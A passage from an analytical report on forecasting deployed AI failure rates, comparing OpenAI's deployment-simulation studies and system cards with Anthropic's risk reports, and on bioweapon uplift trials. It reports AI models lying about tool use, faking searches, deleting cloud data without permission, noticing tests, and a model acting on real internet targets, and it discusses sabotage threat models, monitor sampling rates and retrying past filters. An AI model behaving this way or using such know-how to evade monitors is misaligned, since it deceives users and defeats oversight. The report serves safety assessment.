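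5. A grader (in the study, GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt for each behaviour) labels every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast failure rate.
6. After release, the developer runs the same graders on production traffic, the real conversations that the new model handles, and compares the two rates.

The unit is one reply, so these rates apply to a count of messages.

One advantage is that the candidate model is unlikely to identify the conversations as a test. Models often recognise evaluations and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional evaluation they tried.

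The sample leaves out ChatGPT users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, the Temporary Chat mode, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat, in which case the sample understates deliberate misuse. The method also replaces only one reply, so the old model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

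The check after release can also miss grading errors. The same graders produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, so a grader that misses half of all cases will halve both numbers, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and treated GPT-5.4 as the real test. They registered predictions for 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content or mishandled sensitive conversations, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. They took the prompts from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and the outcomes from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March 2026.

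The researchers filed their first predictions around the time of the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their final predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would typically be forecast at about 15 or about 7. The median for GPT-5.4 alone is the same, but the errors vary widely, as a selection of the 20 behaviours shows. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

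| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times |
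| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so an assessor who needs a cautious figure can't use these forecasts as upper bounds.

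To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because the prompts now matched, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that their software for sampling replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed theirs.

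### Whether it beats simpler forecasts

The simplest forecast is that each behaviour's rate will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than this forecast did for 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues emphasise this second comparison because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But the comparison favours the simulation, because it leaves out the cases in which "no change" was nearly right, and a developer doesn't know before release which cases those will be.

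The other rival is the test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards, known as Challenging Prompts. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it is adversarial by selection. It covers only disallowed content. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. (Across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation was right about 84% of such changes.)

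Three of the 13 changes concern extremist content, and they account for half of the misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model had a perfect score on that part of the test, so it could not predict a change in either direction. The simulation is counted as correct on all three, but the evidence is weak because its forecasts moved by only about 0.6 per 100,000 replies each time, or roughly one reply in a sample of 200,000. With extremist content excluded, the simulation is correct on nine of the ten remaining changes and Challenging Prompts on seven.

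Williams and colleagues also converted the Challenging Prompts scores into rates by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than these rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as a confirmed result because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecast after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation was closer in eight of nine categories.

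The evidence supports using the simulation as an additional source of information, particularly when a rate is about to change a lot. It is weaker evidence that the forecast rate is accurate enough to multiply by a billion.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside assessors have no access to ChatGPT's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for those logs. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and graded the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour. They then compared the resulting rates with production rates, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

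About 95% of the predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, or a factor of about 11. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the predictions were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they were imprecise for estimating harm. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could mean a true rate of about 1 to 110, or between 9,000 and 1.1 million failures in a billion replies. In the related experiment by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

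The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll tie to agentic use, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. If that figure compares averages, a few extreme misses must account for most of it, because nearly all the predictions were within a factor of 11. The predictions were probably worse because WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

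Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Withholding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### The rarest failure a sample can reveal

A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies will appear on average once in a simulation of that size. OpenAI gives this rate as the lowest the method can measure. At that rate, the simulation has a 37% chance of containing no cases. By the rule of three, the rate must be 3 in 200,000 for a 95% chance of at least one case.

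Finding a kind of failure that nobody has defined takes more than one example. For the audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that their software would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a 5% overall chance of missing one. Under these assumptions, a behaviour is reasonably certain to appear ten times if the sample contains 20 cases on average, or 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. They found no new behaviour above that rate.

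The table converts these limits into numbers of failures. The last column is based on the first section's estimate of 4.3 billion ChatGPT messages a day and on the assumption that the new model answers all of them.

| Detection limit | Rate per 100,000 replies | Failures per billion messages | Failures a day at 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case expected in 200,000 replies | 0.5 | 5,000 | 21,500 |
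| 95% chance of a case in 200,000 replies | 1.5 | 15,000 | 64,500 |
| 95% chance of a case in 100,000 replies (WildChat) | 3 | 30,000 | 129,000 |
| New behaviour in the audit of 700,000 | 2.86 | 28,600 | 123,000 |

A failure that happens more than 20,000 times a day would not appear at all in over a third of simulations of 200,000 replies. Measuring a change in the rate is even harder. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 10 times in a sample of that size, or about 20 times if the next model doubled the rate. Chance alone moves such counts by three or four, so the doubling would be barely distinguishable from random variation.

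More computing power helps only slowly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, as the methods in the previous section do, and recommend keeping adversarial tests for the rarest and most serious failures.

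### When a release attracts new uses

Deployment Simulation does not estimate how many people will use the new model. An assessor has to forecast usage separately, and errors in the failure rate and the usage forecast multiply. If the actual failure rate is 1.5 times the forecast and usage is twice the forecast, there will be three times as many failures as expected.

The rate itself also depends on what people use the model for. Write wₖ for the share of messages that belong to use k, such as homework or coding, and rₖ for the candidate's failure rate in that use. The overall rate is

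r = Σ wₖ rₖ

The simulation measures the candidate's failure rate on each kind of task but takes each task's share of use from the old model's users. Suppose that long agentic tasks make up 1% of messages and fail once in 1,000, while everything else fails once in 100,000. The overall rate is then about 2 in 100,000. If the candidate is better at agentic tasks and their share rises to 10% as a result, the overall rate becomes about 11 in 100,000, even though the model behaves as it did in the simulation. If total use also doubles, there are about 11 times as many failures.

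This kind of shift was modest in the GPT-5.4 study. Even with perfect software, differences between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations would have left the worst estimate off by a factor of 2.5. But this was an easy case, with one incremental release in a familiar product. The measurements also covered only the second and third weeks after release, before people had much time to find new uses. Williams and colleagues caution against taking the results as evidence that the method would remain accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

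Comparing weekly figures, the researchers found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. They had sampled prompts from long periods, and now think that using only the latest weeks would reduce the error.

A simulation built from old conversations contains no examples of a use that did not exist when they took place, however large or recent the sample. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month had added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model. Replaying old chats would reveal little about how such agents fail. Forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations were two or three years out of date, give some idea of the possible error. They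 were tolerably accurate for ordinary conversation but failed for the agentic categories, where use had changed most.

New uses are also unlikely to be random, because people come to a new model for what it does better than the last one. The share of messages therefore grows fastest in the areas where the developer has the least experience. An assessor can allow for this by estimating a failure rate for each use separately and testing different assumptions about each use's share of messages. For uses with no history, the assessor has to estimate both the rate and the share from sources other than the logs.

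### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has included estimates of this kind in its system cards since March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used them mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, also includes estimates from production-like conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) goes further and gives explicit forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. For example, it predicts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. To judge changes, OpenAI compared its simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5, so that flaws common to both simulations would tend to cancel out. Only two changes in disallowed content were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test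 was lenient, allowing up to one false alarm for every ten behaviours on average.

OpenAI concluded that the rate of sexual content remained low and did not alter the model's overall risk. The forecast does not include the number of messages. A rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would mean about 200,000 more disallowed replies per billion messages, before any safeguards outside the model block some of them.

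The same card should have been the first chance to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. OpenAI says it could not do this fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and promises to prioritise such comparisons in future cards. As a narrower check, it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. This tests the software but not the forecast, because the prompts already come from the period in question and the mix of uses can't shift. The research paper by Williams and colleagues does compare forecasts with outcomes for GPT-5.4.

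The sections on disallowed content and alignment in the GPT-6 Astra card contain no forecast for ChatGPT and do not check the GPT-5.6 forecasts. OpenAI instead simulated its own employees' use of Codex. An untested agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model imitates the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code. On 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

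Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. Astra's overall rate works out to about 630 serious flags per million tasks. OpenAI cautions against applying this figure to outside customers, because their work differs from that of its own staff.

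## What system cards and risk reports say about usage volume

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol give the number of failures per 100,000 replies but leave out the total number of replies. We can compare other safety documents by whether they state a usage volume, what unit they use, whether their conclusions depend on it, and whether the figure is an upper bound or a guess.

Anthropic's documents provide the most information, because the company publishes risk reports as well as system cards. A risk report assesses all of a developer's models and safeguards together, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers one new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

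### "Usage patterns" without a number

One danger that Anthropic assesses is sabotage, in which an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. In February Anthropic called the likelihood of this "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns". It would consider such harm very unlikely if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people reviewed everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely ran large technical projects with very little oversight.

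Both examples describe how people use a model but not how much they use it. That omission matters when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one agent task in a million leads to a serious attempt at sabotage. On average, a company that runs a thousand tasks a day would wait almost three years for the first attempt, while a company that runs a million would face one every day, even if its staff supervised the model just as closely. Anthropic describes the use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in terms that could apply to either company. It calls its own use heavy and expects the public, governments and technology companies to use the model "to a substantial degree".

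The conclusion that the risk is "very low but not negligible" depends on usage volume, because Anthropic's main claim does not rule out every kind of dangerous goal. Anthropic believes that the model has no dangerous *coherent* goals, meaning goals it would pursue consistently across many interactions, but accepts that a model might pursue dangerous goals only in some situations. The number of tasks determines how often those situations arise, so a very low risk requires either few tasks or safeguards that stop nearly every attempt.

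### Dozens of queries over weeks

For biological weapons, Anthropic counts the queries a single attacker would need. This is a better unit than total traffic for a harm that requires a deliberate attacker. Anthropic expects the work to take months and a non-expert to need persistent guidance, with dozens of queries spread over weeks or longer.

Because of this assumption, the company prioritizes jailbreaks that work on almost any question in the field and leave the model's answers accurate, which it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works for only one afternoon, or that makes the answers worse, matters less because an attacker could not rely on it for a whole project.

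A conservative assessor would assume the smallest number of answers that could make a real difference to an attacker, although for most volume figures the cautious choice is a high one. The more answers an attacker needs, the more chances the filters have to block one, so assuming "dozens" makes the safeguards look stronger than assuming "three" would. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It says it has no confident view on this and would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions turned out to be enough.

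The inference also requires that attackers can't keep trying. Suppose the filters let through one attempt in ten, independently each time. The chance that 30 questions all get through on the first attempt is 1 in 10^30. But an attacker who can repeat each question until it works needs only about ten attempts per question, or 300 in all, which is five a day over two months. In this example, the public is protected only if Anthropic notices and bans the attacker before the 300th attempt. Real filters don't fail independently. They may block a particular question every time, and a good jailbreak may get past them every time.

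### One day in five to ten

In its February report, Anthropic repeats an expectation from its May 2025 safeguards report. It expects highly effective universal jailbreaks that anybody can find with a web search to be available on one day in every 5 to 10, "or less". This estimate is close to a conservative bound, and the record so far supports it, since Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in at least the six months before February. It learned of private ones from outside testers and from a bug bounty with over 100 active hackers a month, but most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse.

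How much help an attacker could get depends on how the open days are distributed as well as on their share. One day in 5 to 10 is about 36 to 73 days a year. If those days are scattered, the attacker faces constant interruptions, although a patient one could save up questions. Thirty questions over two months would come to between three and five on each open day. If the days fall in one block, a single unpatched jailbreak lasts five to ten weeks, long enough for the weeks of guidance that Anthropic thinks a novice needs. The argument therefore depends on how long the longest opening lasts. The evidence on this is less reassuring, because Anthropic says that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks its testers found.

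The expectation also applies to only one developer. Anthropic uses the "very low" rating for both the marginal risk of its models, compared with a world that has other developers' models, and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In the second case, an attacker can use whichever model has a working jailbreak that day. With five such developers and independent jailbreaks, at least one model would be vulnerable on 41% of days if each model were vulnerable one day in ten, and on 67% if each were vulnerable one day in five. The true rate is probably well below the ceiling, since Anthropic had seen no public jailbreaks. But an assessor who relies on the ceiling cannot apply one company's figure to the whole industry.

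Anthropic's May 2025 report proposed collecting better data through offline monitoring, which searches past conversations and could measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February the company had deprioritized this work because it had not found the results actionable enough.

### Users without biological filters

Anthropic exempts some customers from its biological filters because the filters would block their legitimate work. According to its February report, a major life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people have one. Claude Gov, a version for classified American government networks, has no cap on users. Anthropic will serve as many authorised users as its capacity allows, and notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances.

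Only the 10,000 figure is an upper bound. The few hundred is the number of exemptions at one moment, and Anthropic expects to grant more. For Claude Gov, the company relies on vetting instead of a limit, so the risk is very low only if a tiny share of users is dangerous. If one exempt user in 100,000 would misuse the model or lose an account to someone who would, the expected number of such users would be 0.1 among 10,000 exemptions and 20 among two million. Clearance checks may well make the share much lower, and Claude Gov runs only on isolated networks, but an assessor would still need to estimate the share before calling the risk very low for an unlimited number of users.

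The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the list was also incomplete, because roughly 50,000 contractors were working without the filters. According to the article, this gap led Anthropic to revise its February rating to "low".

### Limited release as a reason for lower risk

In February, Anthropic listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause serious harm. Six concern the company's own research, code, data and computers. In the other two, a model could sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions inside a major government. The April assessment of Mythos Preview covered only the first six.

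Anthropic's report does not consider risk pathways based on external use. The company says these risks were reduced enough to leave out because it had offered the model to "a small set of external customers" and not to the general public. It rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

Limited release reduces some risks, such as bad medical advice, roughly in proportion to the number of users, and it leaves fewer people looking for jailbreaks. But the two omitted pathways depend less on how many customers there are than on who they are. If one of a few customers were a rival AI developer that used the model to write its training code, the chance of sabotage at that developer would be about the same as after a general release. To drop that pathway, an assessor needs to know that no such customer has the model, or that such customers use it only for work where sabotage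 would do little damage. In February, Anthropic expected governments and some other frontier AI developers to use Opus 4.6.

People who aren't approved customers can also gain access to a restricted model, so a list of approved customers is an upper bound on use only if nobody else can get in. In April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The Next Web reports that they could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

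Low external use also has a drawback, because a model with a small set of customers produces less evidence of its safety. In the same update, Anthropic argues that earlier models could not have hidden coherent dangerous goals "reliably across high volume usage", so the absence of warning signs is evidence that they are safe. By the rule of three, ten million monitored tasks without an incident would put the incident rate below about 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the number of monitored tasks, which "high volume" does not specify. The argument also fails for a model that stays cautious to avoid being caught, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because its capabilities had risen by more than in previous releases.

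The type of release also affects what Anthropic must publish. Its policy requires a new discussion of risk when the company "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model, however many people use it. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to do so.

### External and internal use in August

The August report restores both omitted pathways and makes a separate claim about external use. Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm from external usage is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claim covers misalignment that Anthropic knows about and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the supporting argument, which is that external use is probably lower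 in volume and more conservative.

Whether internal or external use is larger depends on which models are counted and in what unit. The assessment centres on Mythos 5, which is available by invitation, and Model 2, an unreleased model that only Anthropic uses. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5 with more filters. If Fable 5's traffic counts, external use might well be larger than internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), mentions a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5 but gives no figure.

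Whether external or internal use is larger could depend on the unit of measurement. A million customers who each ask for a recipe create more conversations than a thousand engineers running agents all day, but the engineers' agents may take more actions and have far more opportunity to do damage. For this threat, exposure is the amount of work in which a model could tamper with something important. External use could involve many more conversations but less exposure, which is perhaps what Anthropic means by calling it conservative.

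Lower external exposure would not by itself show that external use is the smaller danger. Anthropic describes harm from most internal threats as "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from external use as only "somewhat likely" to be. If those terms meant, to use invented numbers, 80% and 60%, then 20% of the potential harm would remain inside the company and 40% outside. External use would then be the smaller danger only if it created less than half as much potential harm before mitigation. If the rate and severity of misbehaviour are the same in both settings, external exposure must be less than half of internal exposure. The claim would also need rechecking whenever customers' use grows faster than Anthropic's own.

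There is no separate place for volume in the underlying model. It divides misalignment into three types and estimates each one as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm not mitigated

Anthropic defines the total as the harm from all misaligned computations in the models concerned. Doubling use at the same rate of misbehaviour therefore doubles the middle factor, but readers given only a verbal rating of that factor can't tell what volume of use it is based on. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it helps, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm from individual computations.

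Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic counts an attempt to copy Claude by training another model on its output as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copied model improves on risky tasks, according to ai.rud.is. This threshold works as a defence only if Anthropic can link the transcripts to one attacker, who might collect 100 from each of 100 accounts.

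Anthropic changed its overall risk rating because of incidents, not growth in use. It raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

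### The documents side by side

The table puts the four questions to Anthropic's three documents and to OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Document and subject | Volume stated | Unit | Does the conclusion depend on it? | Bound or guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: sabotage | "Used heavily" | None | Yes, through "usage patterns" | Description |
| Anthropic, February: novice's need for help | Dozens over weeks or months | Queries per attacker | Yes | Guess |
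| Anthropic, February: public jailbreaks | At most 1 in 5–10 | Days | Yes | Expected ceiling |
| Anthropic, February: filter exemptions | Up to 10,000; a few hundred; uncapped | Users | Partly, alongside vetting | One cap, one count, one without limit |
| Anthropic, April: external use | "A small set" | Customers | Yes, two pathways dropped | Description |
| Anthropic, August: external use | Lower than internal use | None | Partly | Comparison |
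| OpenAI, GPT-5.6: ChatGPT forecasts | None with the forecast | Rates per 100,000 replies | No, it rests on rates | Neither |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: coding agents | 54,218 simulated tasks | Tasks | Only for the precision of the rate | Size of the test |

Anthropic mostly gives figures for attackers, exempt users and days of exposure, while OpenAI gives figures for failures in a sample. The two approaches suit different harms. Neither company's figures in the table set an upper limit on a model's total use before its next assessment.

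### Why a rate alone gives no count

To convert a failure rate into a number of failures, a reader needs to know the unit the rate is measured in, such as replies or conversations, and how many of those units there are. OpenAI gives the unit for GPT-5.6 Sol, forecasting harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. At the first section's estimate of 4.3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, this rate would produce about 370,000 harassing replies a day if the model answered every message, and 37,000 if it answered a tenth of them.

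Results from special test sets are harder to convert into a number of bad answers in real use. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Estimating the number of bad answers would require knowing how many such conversations take place, not just the total traffic. And if the test prompts are harder than what users typically write, the test would overstate the failure rate in real use.

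Sometimes a reported rate combines several models, so it doesn't show how often each one misbehaved. According to ai.rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, and in ten of those runs (8%) a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but a reader would need the number of Mythos 5 runs to work out its rate. Even that rate would apply only to a model with internet access and its normal safeguards removed. A forecast for public use would also require the number of agents working under similar conditions.

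Anthropic's figures on internal monitoring have the reverse problem, because they give a count of suspicious cases without the total number of sessions. The company checks 25% of the important actions of common coding agents with its stronger monitor, and 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which a model uses tools. About 50 suspicious cases a week reach human reviewers. Those cases might come from a hundred thousand agent sessions or from a hundred million, which would imply very different rates of suspicious behavior by the models. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That would be 14.5% of 10 million accounts but 1.45% of 100 million, and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

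### Reasons for withholding traffic figures

Anthropic's April update lists two general grounds for removing text from its public risk reports: the information would increase the risk of misuse, or it is commercially sensitive and its release would harm the company more than it would benefit the public. Neither ground mentions traffic, but both could cover it.

The first reason is plausible for some volume data. An attacker who knew how many conversations a monitoring team had to search could estimate the chance of going unnoticed. For a similar reason, Anthropic withheld details of how its internal monitors can fail, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Yet it published the share of traffic each monitor samples, which would seem to help an attacker more than the total volume would.

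Commercial secrecy is a more convincing explanation, because traffic figures for each model would show rivals which products sell. The explanation is weaker for a company's total use, since OpenAI announces its weekly users and Google's parent company reports API tokens with its financial results. Developers could also disclose how much use has grown since the last assessment without revealing the volume.

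Developers sometimes lack information about how their models are used. Anthropic wrote in February that it knew less about how outsiders used Opus 4.6 than about its own use. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which limits what it can learn about the purpose of each conversation. These agreements are a poor reason for not knowing the amount of use, because a company has to measure that to bill for it. Anthropic now plans to retain data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests.

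Critics have challenged Anthropic's redactions more than its lack of published traffic figures, but one of their proposed remedies applies to both. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents to review a draft of the August report. The Next Web reports that one criticism in the review was that Anthropic had completely removed an informative incident when it could have included an abstracted version, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Anthropic could abstract traffic figures in the same way, by publishing a range or a ratio of external to internal use. A ratio would be enough to test the August claim.

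Independent reviewers could also check exact figures in confidence, but so far their access has been narrow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examines the argument in the August report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August one.

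## From uplift per attacker to expected number of attacks

For deliberate misuse, the volume an assessor needs is the number of attacks, which depends on how many people try and how often each of them tries. Developers mostly measure something else. An uplift study compares people who do a task with AI help against people who do the same task without it, so its result describes what a model does for one attacker. An estimate of harm needs three more factors:

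expected harm per year = N × k × p × D

N is the number of threat actors, k is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. An attempt means a whole attack, which Anthropic assumes would take dozens of queries for a biological weapon.

AI can change all four factors. With primes marking the values once AI is available, the marginal risk from AI is N′k′p′D′ − NkpD, and harm is multiplied by (N′/N) × (k′/k) × (p′/p) × (D′/D). An uplift study estimates only p′/p. If AI doubles both each attacker's chance of success and the number of people who try, harm quadruples, but the study will show only a doubling.

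### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of this kind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

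The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides the scores to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The higher mark was out of reach in this trial, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%. (Anthropic also gives an alternative mark of 0.8 for "raw uplift".)

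Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. The small size of the groups was enough to justify that caution. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around both the 25% and the 63%. If those are standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.7 to 3.7 times, with the threshold well inside it. The trial also can't supply the p in the formula, because a rubric score is not a probability of success and every participant's plan contained critical failures. It can only suggest how p might change.

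Anthropic gives no number of attackers alongside the threshold. It says that it is unsure how measured uplift translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Such a model needs some figure for attempts, since uplift alone implies no particular amount of harm. Suppose that Anthropic would accept added harm of T per year and that AI changes only the chance of success. Then

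highest acceptable uplift = 1 + T / (NkpD)

A threshold of 2.8 means accepting added harm of up to 1.8 times the harm attackers would cause without the model. With twice as many attackers, the same T would allow an uplift of only 1.9, and Opus 4 would clearly have failed. Just 18% more attackers than the threshold assumes would lower the limit to 2.53, the value measured for Opus 4, and nobody knows the number of would-be bioterrorists that precisely.

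Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the same 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.6, noting that the trial was not repeated. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it is still unclear whether strong safeguards are needed. The report includes a change in the number of potential threat actors among the reasons Anthropic would reconsider its view of the threat, but gives no baseline for that number.

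Other developers also set their thresholds on help per person. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as converging on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold for biology. It accepts that a threshold based on the likelihood and severity of harm would measure risk directly, but considers such a threshold hard to implement reliably. Uplift is also hard to judge. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's more recent finding that this model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon. The reviewers agree with the conclusion but object that it depends "inordinately" on a few human experts.

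### Uplift in the laboratory

How much a model helps depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, a factor of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio.

Laboratory work has shown much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted the core laboratory tasks for building a virus, with either AI or the internet alone. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, against five of 76 with the internet (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells,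 compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

The main result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The difference in percentage points is more informative. Calculated from the published counts, it lies between about 10 points worse and 7 points better with AI. A very large effect from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, at least for people like these participants. The trial did not test the stronger models released since.

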